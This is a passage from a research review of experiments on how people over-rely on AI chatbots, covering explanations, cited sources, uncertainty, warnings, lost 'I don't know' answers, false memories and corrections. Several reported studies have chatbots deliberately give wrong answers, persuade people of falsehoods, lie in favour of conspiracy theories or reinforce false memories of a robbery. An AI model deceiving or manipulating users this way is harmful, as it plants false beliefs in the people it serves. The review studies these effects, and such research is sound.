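| Links to sources, added to an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 78.2% → 79.9% | 82.8% → 76.9% |
| Reasons for uncertainty, instead of reasons for the verdict (Warren and colleagues) | 76.1% → 71.4% | 39.5% → 32.1% |

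Only the links reduced the acceptance of errors without also reducing the acceptance of right answers.

#### Arguments for and against

The two-sided explanation made people more cautious in general, but more so when the AI was wrong. Compared with people shown the one-sided argument, they accepted 6.3 fewer of every 100 right answers and 11.1 fewer of every 100 wrong ones. If rejecting a right answer does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, the two-sided explanation is better only when the AI is wrong more than 36% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 5%. Both thresholds are rough because the percentages used to calculate them are rough.

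Of the four versions, only the two-sided one did visibly better than no explanation on both right and wrong answers. Si and colleagues tried a similar remedy for fact-checking, in which the model explained why a claim might be true and why it might be false. This reduced overreliance, but people did not do significantly better than with a search engine. Combining search results with ordinary explanations was no better than search results alone.

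A two-sided explanation can help only if the model finds the real weakness. For the refrigerator figure, an argument against 17% might have been that restaurants vary in size. That is true, but it would have left the six-year lifetime unquestioned.

#### Sources and evidence

Links to sources raised agreement with Theta's right answers by 4 points and lowered agreement with its wrong answers by 8, averaged over replies with and without explanations. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and provided links, people who opened at least one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none and 19.5% when there were no links. People who open links may be more careful in other ways, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

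Adding an explanation undid much of the benefit of links. Participants accepted 68.2% of wrong answers that had links alone and 76.9% of those that had both links and an explanation. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant and mostly accurate sources, but chatbots sometimes cite pages that do not support the claim or do not exist. Several participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so bad sources could make overreliance worse.

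People read far more evidence when they don't have to leave the page. Warren and colleagues showed 208 participants eight AI verdicts on factual claims, each with two documents in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both documents every time. Explanations reduced this reading, with 83% opening every document in the group without explanations, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them.

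Participants accepted only about a third of the wrong verdicts, far fewer than in the other experiments. Warren and colleagues think that access to the evidence made people more critical. The response options may also have mattered, because participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research", and choosing more research had no downside for them. Every group could read the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

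*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares two aids for people who check an AI's answers against a PDF. Explanations from a language model made people rely on the answers and trust the AI more than they did with the PDF alone. The other aid, TopK, reduced reliance and tended to make people reject answers too often.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of AI responses, first without explanations and then with them, such as supporting passages or links between each statement and its source. The responses people trusted were not always the better ones.

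#### Stated uncertainty

Warren and colleagues expected reasons for uncertainty to work better than reasons for the verdict. For example, one document might contradict the claim while another partly agrees with it. Participants who saw reasons for uncertainty used 32.1% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 39.5% for those who saw reasons for the verdict and 35.5% for those who saw neither. They also used slightly fewer right verdicts than either of the other groups, and none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. Some participants found the explanations confusing. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

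All three groups also saw a percentage for the AI's certainty, which may have left the explanations little to add. People used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. Favouring the high-certainty verdicts could not help them, because the researchers had balanced high and low certainty across right and wrong verdicts. In ordinary use, a certainty score helps only to the extent that the model is less certain when it is wrong.

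In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT study, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers. Seeing the probabilities made students warier of its answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. They recovered from 7.5 percentage points more errors than students who saw only the answers, but agreed with 7.5 points fewer right answers, and their accuracy fell slightly.

In the visual puzzles, the probabilities came from a different model and were more informative. Students who saw them scored 60.5%. Cohen and colleagues then took the same students' answers and replaced each one with the AI's answer whenever the AI's top probability was well ahead of the next. This simple rule scored 69.5%, so the students had not fully used the information in the probabilities. Nobody has yet tested the rule on a new group.

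Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which hedged phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance. Such phrases can also lead people to reject right answers, so they would do more good than harm only if a chatbot used them mainly when it was wrong.

#### General warnings

Many organisations attach a standing notice that their chatbot can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals or universities offer on their own behalf, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies considered. In one study, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how readily medical students followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general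 but did not reduce the influence of the particular false claims they read.

Bo and colleagues tested disclaimers and other interventions with LSAT questions and numerical estimates, and two other papers describe the results differently. Marusich and colleagues report that a persistent disclaimer tended to improve appropriate reliance, while Palod and colleagues report that the interventions reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance.

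Warnings about specific weaknesses look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people who learned where an AI system tended to fail caught more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three tasks. The refrigerator analyst, for example, might be told that the chatbot is often wrong about how long equipment lasts.

Blanchard and colleagues also found that nearly every study measured whether people relied on the answer, but few measured whether they doubted it or tried to check it. So when a warning fails, researchers usually can't tell whether people ignored it or checked the answer and missed the error. None of the studies varied the type of content, so it is unknown whether people look more closely at a number or a citation than at the rest of a chatbot's reply.

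## Experiments on confidence, abstention and repeated errors

The experiments on explanations mostly measured whether people adopted a particular answer. Wrong advice can also make people more confident, or lead them to answer when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know. People may keep following an adviser that has been wrong every time. Three research groups studied these effects in 2026, using errors they had planted or provoked.

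### Accuracy with right and wrong advice

Shaw and Nave gave people seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tempts them into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and a tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right (25 points higher) and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong (14 points lower). These averages include the nearly half of questions on which people never opened the chat. When they did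 open it, they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time.

At these rates, people would do better with the chatbot than alone as long as it was right on more than 36% of the questions. The threshold is so low because people working alone got most of the questions wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer as the chatbot. The 80% therefore overstates how much the chatbot changed people's minds. Users who know a subject well would get more questions right on their own, so right advice would correct fewer mistakes and wrong advice could replace more correct answers.

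The three studies together covered 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73% of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 20% of the time, and rejected it but still answered wrongly 7% of the time. Shaw and Nave call the first outcome "cognitive surrender" and the second "offloading". Because they classify answers by outcome, someone who carefully checked the chatbot's reasoning and found it convincing would still count as having surrendered.

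#### Working against the clock

The second study gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per question and the rest unlimited time. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one question. The table shows the share of right answers:

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| People who used the chatbot at most once | 51.5% | 34.0% |
| People who used it more often, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
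| People who used it more often, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

Frequent users lost eight or nine points under the time limit, compared with 14 points on the question without the chatbot. When the chatbot was right, frequent users with limited time did much better than people who had unlimited time but no chatbot. But people chose how often to use the chatbot, so frequent users may have differed from the others in other ways.

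People under time pressure consulted the chatbot slightly less often than everyone else and followed its wrong answers about as often, although Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on it more. People under time pressure were worse at replacing a wrong answer with the right one. In the combined data, those who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong ended up with the right answer in 6% of cases under time pressure, compared with 20% overall.

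### Confidence when the advice is wrong

In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who had the chatbot reported 77% confidence on average, compared with 65% for those who worked alone. Their accuracy was only about five points higher, so the gap between confidence and accuracy widened from about 20 points to about 26. Confidence did not clearly fall as the chatbot gave more wrong answers.

Participants in the third study reported their confidence after every question. Confidence averaged 82% when the chatbot was available and 78% when it wasn't, and it did not differ detectably by whether the chatbot's advice was right or wrong. The odds of a right answer were still 22% higher for every ten extra points of confidence.

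Advice can lower confidence as well as raise it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people in which advice labelled as coming from AI contradicted their own judgement. Their confidence fell, and it fell more among those who rejected the advice. A chatbot's answer may reassure people who have no firm view but unsettle those who do. If so, wrong advice can harm even people who reject it, by making them doubt a correct answer.

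### Losing "I don't know"

Before chatbots, the refrigerator analyst might have written in the memo that the replacement rate was unknown. A colleague reading that would know to look the figure up, but would have no such prompt if the memo gave a wrong number. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to AI stops people from leaving such gaps.

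The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform or the type of car a character drives, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would make something up. They recorded its answers in the first experiment and showed them to people in the other four. Only 2 of the 18 recorded answers match the answer key, so someone who copied the AI every time would score about 11%.

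In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In the second, the share fell from 44% to 3%. The other three experiments also tested payment. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for people without AI and the second for people with it:

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know" | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | No | 17.3% → 1.4% | 27.6% → 10.0% |
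| AI on request | Yes | 21.1% → 1.8% | 33.4% → 17.3% |
| AI on request, frequent reminders of payment | No | 31.7% → 1.7% | 27.8% → 10.5% |
| AI on request, frequent reminders of payment | Yes | 40.7% → 7.8% | 26.9% → 16.0% |
| AI shown automatically | No | 34.5% → 1.2% | 27.1% → 7.2% |
| AI shown automatically | Yes | 39.3% → 7.1% | 27.1% → 14.3% |

Among people who were not paid for accuracy, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% on average, slightly below the score for pure copying. One experiment also measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the unpaid group. In that experiment, people without AI declined to answer only 17% of the time, perhaps because being asked to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

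The AI led people to give wrong answers even to some questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. In the experiment with reminders, unpaid participants gave about 41 wrong answers per 100 questions without AI and 88 with it. On balance, about 30 of the 47 extra errors replaced an "I don't know", and the other 17 replaced a correct answer. The effect was just as strong when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries do in many search engines.

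Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people could not have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was almost always wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. Anyone who expected the AI to be right about a film 80% of the time had good reason to answer. That expectation was not foolish, because GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often answered correctly when the researchers gave them the same questions, although all three failed on the question about the car.

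The experiments therefore measure the harm when a chatbot is far less reliable than its users assume. With a reliable chatbot, people would mostly replace "I don't know" with right answers. Nobody has yet tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" responses as much. If it does, the remaining errors will be harder to find, because answers to questions that people would once have left blank will look like all the others.

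### Paying people to be right

Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants for accuracy. These participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so they could expect to gain from answering only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. Under this rule, people without AI in the experiment with reminders would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions, and those with AI about 36 cents.

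Paid participants asked the AI about fewer questions than unpaid ones (4.5 out of six, compared with 5.3, in the experiment with reminders) and gave more right answers. When AI output appeared automatically, payment doubled the share of right answers from 7% to 14%. But paid participants still declined to answer at most 8% of questions when they had AI. Larger sums or a threat to people's reputations might have had more effect.

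In their third study, Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback. Of the 450 participants, 238 received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned straight after each question whether they had been right. The others received neither. Among those who consulted the chatbot:

| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 87.6% | 20.0% |
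| Payment and feedback | 92.2% | 42.3% |

Payment and feedback led people to follow more of the right advice and reject more of the wrong advice, which raised d′ from about 0.3 to 1.2. They still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

Payment and feedback raised accuracy from 42% to 64% on the one question without the chatbot, so part of the improvement came from people thinking harder in general. The study can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, because everyone got both or neither. The size of the effect probably depends on the task. Someone who tries harder can solve the bat-and-ball problem, but effort alone won't reveal what car a character drove in a film they have never seen, or how long a restaurant refrigerator lasts. In those cases, an incentive can only encourage people to look for another source or admit that they don't know.

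### Whether people notice an unreliable adviser

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people learn from experience which chatbots to trust. In the first, students learned the correct answer after every question. The chatbot that had been right four times persuaded 95% of them, but the one that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61%.

In the second experiment, students got no feedback, and the difference disappeared. They adopted the chatbot's fifth answer 90% of the time if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had always been wrong. These students were unsure of their own answers, so the formula for chance switching predicts that nearly 40% would have changed their minds anyway.

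The third experiment made persuasion harder. The last question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, on average 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Chance would account for only about 3% of switches at that level of confidence. Jones and colleagues assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. Some had a conversation with the AI, while others saw only a hint that named an answer and gave no reasons. The table shows how many gave up their right answer:

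| | Adviser right on the first four questions | Adviser wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of students, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the AI's four errors made students warier.

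Feedback helped protect students from the bad adviser's mistakes but left them more vulnerable to the good adviser's. Of the students who had seen the AI proved right four times, two-thirds gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Their trust was reasonable given the AI's record, but a good record is little help in predicting which answer will be wrong. Most people who use a chatbot at work are in a similar position, because today's models are usually right. Feedback on past answers may do more to justify their general trust than to help them spot the next error.

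#### Rejecting an error but not the adviser

Students without feedback noticed some errors. On the first four questions of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with these students in conversation, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 48% if it was false. Yet those who had resisted false answers were no warier on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. An analyst who rejects one odd figure from a chatbot may likewise accept the next one without question.

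Across the experiments, an AI arguing for the truth was about 17 points more persuasive than one arguing for a falsehood when people were 90% sure of their own answer, but only about one point more persuasive when they were 50% sure. People usually ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, where the truth seems to have almost no advantage.

### Why feedback is rare at work

In the experiments, feedback arrived within seconds and came from a source that nobody doubted. Jones and colleagues give several reasons why ordinary users seldom get such feedback. Users mostly ask about things they don't already know, so they can't recognise an error themselves. The results of financial or career advice may take months or years to appear, and they have many causes. Some questions, such as historical or political ones, never get a definite answer.

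The refrigerator company would face most of these problems. If the new warehouse loses money, a manager might blame the price, the sales team or a competitor before suspecting the lifetime figure in a footnote. By then the analyst may have changed jobs and may never hear of the loss. The company got unusually good feedback by accident when the supplier mentioned sixteen-year lifetimes.

An organisation could create its own feedback by checking a sample of chatbot answers against reliable sources and telling the people who had used them the results. This would take less work than checking everything and would show staff how often the chatbot is wrong on their kind of question. But the third experiment suggests that a long run of correct results could make people less careful about answers that nobody has checked.

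### Conversations, bare answers and human advisers

Overall, 42% of students in the third experiment gave up a right answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint. The reasons and the back-and-forth therefore had a much larger effect than a written explanation did in Kim and colleagues' experiment with the chatbot Theta. The adviser's record had a similar effect in both formats, so students may have treated it as a simple cue to reliability rather than as the basis of a relationship.

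The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Advisers of both kinds had to argue for an assigned answer, and everyone received feedback. After the discussion, people held the adviser's answer 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with a human. These figures include cases in which they had agreed from the start. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed, the results were:

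| | GPT-5 | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser always right before | 90% | 51% |
| Adviser right half the time before | 55% | 45% |
| Adviser argued for a true answer | 78% | 65% |
| Adviser argued for a false answer | 63% | 33% |

The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge of the questions, and about half the time they had to argue against their own first answer. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as theirs. A colleague with years of relevant experience would presumably be harder for GPT-5 to beat.

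GPT-5 sometimes supported a true answer with a false detail. One question compared the smoothness of a billiard ball with that of the Earth shrunk to the same size. In several conversations, GPT-5 said Mount Everest would be about 0.15 mm high at that scale, when the correct figure is about 0.04 mm. Someone persuaded by this argument would answer the question correctly but believe the false detail, and none of the measures of reliance would detect that.

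#### A model told to persuade

Jones and colleagues instructed the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information. A chatbot that has simply made a mistake might back down more easily. Even under those instructions, the AI models abandoned their position in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, and their success rate in those cases was very low. The 48% may therefore be too high for ordinary errors about which the user is confident, but it may be too low for the more common case in which the user has no firm opinion, since the figure in the second experiment was 89%.

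All five conversations also took place in one session, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. People who use the same chatbot for months may discover weaknesses that five questions would not reveal.

### Preferences, trust and expertise

People can think highly of an AI's advice without being influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people decided how to donate money after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. People may defer less on questions of values than on questions with a correct answer they don't know.

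General trust in AI did predict reliance in Shaw and Nave's studies. When the chatbot was wrong, people whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about four times the odds of adopting its answer instead of correcting it. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were more likely to correct the wrong answer. But in the time-pressure study, neither of those two traits clearly predicted whether people followed the chatbot's advice.

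Jones and colleagues also found that people who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers but were no harder to persuade. Few participants were experts by any professional standard, and only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced".

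## Experiments on what remains after a correction or after the AI is removed

The refrigerator analyst's demand estimate for a second region was too high, even though the supplier had by then given the right lifetime. Researchers study this kind of persistence by removing the AI or correcting a false claim, then testing people again. Both designs need a comparison group that never saw the AI's errors, because people make some of the same mistakes unaided. They also need both an immediate and a delayed test, because an effect that fades overnight does less harm than one that lasts for months. Most experiments so far lack the delayed test.

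Working with an AI can leave a false belief, a faulty rule or a loss of skill, and researchers need different tests to find each one:

| What remains | In the analyst's case | How it shows in a test |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief | Still thinks restaurant refrigerators last six years | The same wrong answer to the same question |
| A faulty rule | Assumes that all kitchen equipment wears out in about six years | Wrong answers to new questions, in the direction of the AI's error |
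| Lost skill | Can no longer estimate demand without a chatbot | More mistakes of every kind than people who kept working alone |

A false belief and a faulty rule lead a person to the same answer to the original question, so researchers can tell them apart only by testing the person on new cases. People can lose a skill even if the AI they used was always right.

### A rule learned from a biased system

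In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that samples with more dark cells were positive and those with more light cells were negative, and the other half learned the reverse. Under the first rule, a "40/60" sample (40% dark cells, 60% light) was negative. A simulated AI labelled every 40/60 sample positive and all the other samples correctly. Participants could see the mistake by looking at the picture.

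In one experiment, 100 people classified 60 samples with the AI's labels and then 25 more without them, while 99 others worked alone throughout. With the labels, the first group got 35% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 6% for those working alone. Without the labels, the first group's error rate fell to 18%, compared with 5% for the other group. The drop was smaller in a second experiment, from 37% to 33%. Another group in that experiment worked alone first and got only 7% of the 40/60 samples wrong, but their error rate rose to 37% once they had the AI.

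Every sample was new, so these people can't have been remembering the AI's verdict on a particular one. Vicente and Matute consider whether people had learned the AI's rule or were slow to start looking closely again. Inattention should have caused mistakes on the 60/40 samples too, which were just as close to balanced, but people who had used the AI got only 1% or 2% of those wrong. It seems more likely that they had learned a rule, roughly "a few more light cells than dark still means positive".

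People who had used the AI were also more likely to classify samples in the direction of its error when the samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, and so had no correct answer. They did so for 58% of these samples in the first of these experiments and 74% in the second, compared with 43% and 53% for people who had not used the AI. Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent this, since 81% of participants in the second experiment said they had noticed some.

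Vicente and Matute describe a long-term influence, but their participants began the unaided phase in the same session, minutes after the AI was removed, and nobody had told them which of its labels were wrong. Professionals may learn rules from a model similarly. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong's team think the clinicians had intuitively picked up the model's criteria.

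### Warning people about errors

The 2026 paper also tests whether a warning at the start stops people from learning the AI's bias. In the first of three experiments, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the other two, some people read a general warning that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The table gives the share of mistakes on the type of sample that the AI always got wrong:

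| What people read | While using the AI | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First experiment: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First experiment: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second experiment: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second experiment: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third experiment: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third experiment: no warning | 35% | 24% |
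| Third experiment: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the risk of error works better than stating the accuracy rate, although both give the same information. The averages fit that conclusion, but the differences between the groups given these two statements were small enough to be due to chance. In the first experiment, the only clear difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group told nothing, and it appeared only in the later part of the AI phase.

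In the third experiment, the warning barely changed how often people followed the AI's errors, and people who had the AI made about eight times as many of these mistakes as people who never had it. After the AI was removed, the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had always worked alone. Vicente and Matute interpret this as evidence that the warning protected people, but the warned group's error rate was still more than twice as high (15% versus 6%), and it did not differ significantly from the unwarned group's rate either.

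The three experiments are more convincing together than separately. In each, people who had read about the risk of error made fewer of the AI's mistakes afterwards than people who had not. Pooling the published averages gives a reduction of about 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 17. Standing notices had worked less well in most of the chatbot studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, perhaps because people in these experiments could catch the error by looking at the picture.

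The warnings did no visible harm, since people still classified the other samples almost perfectly, but they could do that without help. In a task where people need the AI, the same warning might lead them to reject good advice.

Knowing where the AI fails may matter more than knowing how often it fails. The students who read nothing about accuracy estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups, yet they followed more wrong labels than those groups did. None of the experiments tested a warning that named the type of sample on which the AI failed. In a study that Blanchard and colleagues describe, that kind of warning helped people catch more errors.

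### Judgements that drift towards the AI's

People can also absorb an AI's bias gradually, even when they make their own judgement first. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but a first group of 50 people chose "more sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias. An image classifier trained on those answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

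The model exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", its own tilt was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it chose "more sad" every time. Random answers can't be predicted from the faces, so a model makes the fewest errors by always choosing the more common answer.

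Another 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the model's answer, and could then change theirs. Their first answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they saw any of the model's answers, and 61.4% of the time by the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the model's answer to the same set, so they were not copying it case by case.

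People who saw other participants' answers instead of the model's showed no such drift, partly because those answers were less biased. The drift was also smaller when the researchers presented the model's answers as another person's, with the share of "more sad" answers reaching only 55.3%.

In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points. The two algorithms influenced people about equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more, so someone who believes they have ignored a bad adviser may be wrong.

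The AI was present throughout these tasks, so they show learning rather than persistence. Another experiment came closer to testing what remains after the AI is removed. People chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, before and after seeing pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. They chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards, while a group that saw abstract patterns instead went from 28% to 27%. The second round of choices followed soon after the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot say it is still an open question whether such effects last. They also did not train a new model on the answers of people exposed to the AI's output, so they observed only one cycle of the feedback loop.

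### False memories after a week

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) included a delayed test in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a silent security video of a shop robbery. Most participants then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

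Some people answered these questions on a form, others answered them in a chat with a fixed script, and a control group had no interview. The remaining group talked to a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to confirm the false details and elaborate on them. When one person doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match the records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The person later reported having seen it.

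Everyone then took a memory test, and 194 of them took it again a week later. The table shows how often people "remembered" the five false details:

| Interview | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chat | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The GPT-4 group's rate of false memories held steady, but the gap between it and the control group narrowed from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points because false memories became more common in the control group, which had not used the chatbot. The first memory test may have caused some of that rise, since it asked everyone about details such as the tattoo. Without a control group, the chatbot would have appeared responsible for the GPT-4 group's entire 36.8% rate.

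Confidence in the false details followed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 3, the GPT-4 group averaged 1.02 on the first day and 1.12 a week later, while the control group rose from 0.48 to 0.68. The averages don't show whether the same people kept the same false memories or whether some faded as others appeared.

The chatbot was instructed to reinforce false details, so one that makes an ordinary mistake might cause fewer false memories. The researchers also did not try to correct anyone, so the results can't show how well these memories would survive a correction.

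### When an AI does the correcting

Few experiments seem to have tested what happens when a chatbot retracts its own error. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) come close in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had GPT-4o argue for or against it, with permission to lie. People who heard the case for the theory then learned that the AI had misled them, and had a second conversation in which another copy of the model rebutted the false claims from the first.

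In the first study, the AI's case for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100. The correction lowered it by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points below where they had started. In a second study, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4. One participant was at first 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, 99% sure after the AI argued for it, and 10% sure after the correction.

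Compared with people's starting belief, this looks like a complete reversal, which would be a much better result than in the classic experiments on continued influence. But a comparison with people the AI had not misled may be more informative. Those who only heard the AI argue against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting belief in the first study and 12.9 below it in the second, while those who had been misled and then corrected ended only 5.8 and 3.2 points below. Some of that difference may be a remaining effect of the false claims. The correction may also have been a weaker argument than the full case against the theory.

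Other features of the experiment probably made the correction unusually effective. People were told outright that the AI had deceived them, and the rebuttal covered its false claims one by one. At work, a chatbot's correction is more likely to be a brief "You're right, the lifetime is sixteen years." Costello and colleagues also asked people to rate their belief directly, immediately after the correction. These ratings can't show whether a false detail still affects people's reasoning, as the paint and gas did for Johnson and Seifert's students.

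Some evidence on how long an AI's corrections last comes from experiments on false claims that the AI did not make. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes two experiments run in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. Conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories about each event. When the researchers asked about other conspiracy theories one to two months later, they found lower belief in some analyses but not in others.

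#### Whether people believe the correction

A correction also has to be credible. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) told people that a fall in gun ownership had caused Kentucky's lowest violent crime rate in 50 years. An automated fact-checker then reported that gun ownership had not changed. In a first study with 302 people, supporters of gun control were more likely to keep believing the claim. Participants expected such a system to be right only about 70% of the time, so they had no particular reason to treat its report as final.

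In a second study, 1,072 people read that the fact-checker was either 67% or 97% accurate. Those who read 97% believed the false claim less, and their belief was less closely tied to their views on gun control. The correlation between those views and belief in the claim was 0.34 among people who read 67% and 0.23 among those who read 97%. It was 0.44 in the research group's earlier data from people who saw no correction.

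Some of the remaining belief may not come from having read the claim. Supporters of gun control might have found the claim more plausible even if they had never read it. Neither study included a group that read the claim without a correction, and Amaddio and colleagues did not test people again later.

Their results do suggest that a chatbot may have trouble convincing users when it retracts its own answer. The retraction is evidence that the chatbot makes mistakes, so a user who liked the first answer has a reason to doubt the second. The refrigerator analyst might accept the correct figure more readily from the supplier's data sheet than from a chatbot that had just said six years.

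### Lost skill

Researchers have to follow people for longer to look for a loss of skill. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested 67 people three times over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, judged them again, and judged new items alone.

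The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 points on the items they discussed with it. But their accuracy on new items straight after the discussion was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session. Almost all of this decline came from people judging fake items to be real. The researchers had removed items that the chatbot misjudged before the experiment began, so people are unlikely to have copied these mistakes from the chatbot.

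Accuracy at the start of each session is a better test of lasting skill, because two weeks had passed since people last used the chatbot. It was 6.8 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no decline. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger drop straight after using the chatbot partly reflects short-term dependence or tiredness. The study also had no group that did the same task for four weeks without AI, and such a group might have become tired or bored as well. The study gives good reason to doubt that people learned to spot fake news from the chatbot, but much weaker evidence that they got worse at it.

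The type of help may matter. Glickman and Sharot's accurate algorithm gave its answer after people made each judgement, which worked like ground-truth feedback, and their judgements improved. In the news study, people detected fakes somewhat better afterwards if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29). However, the researchers examined about 20 conversation strategies, so one or two correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

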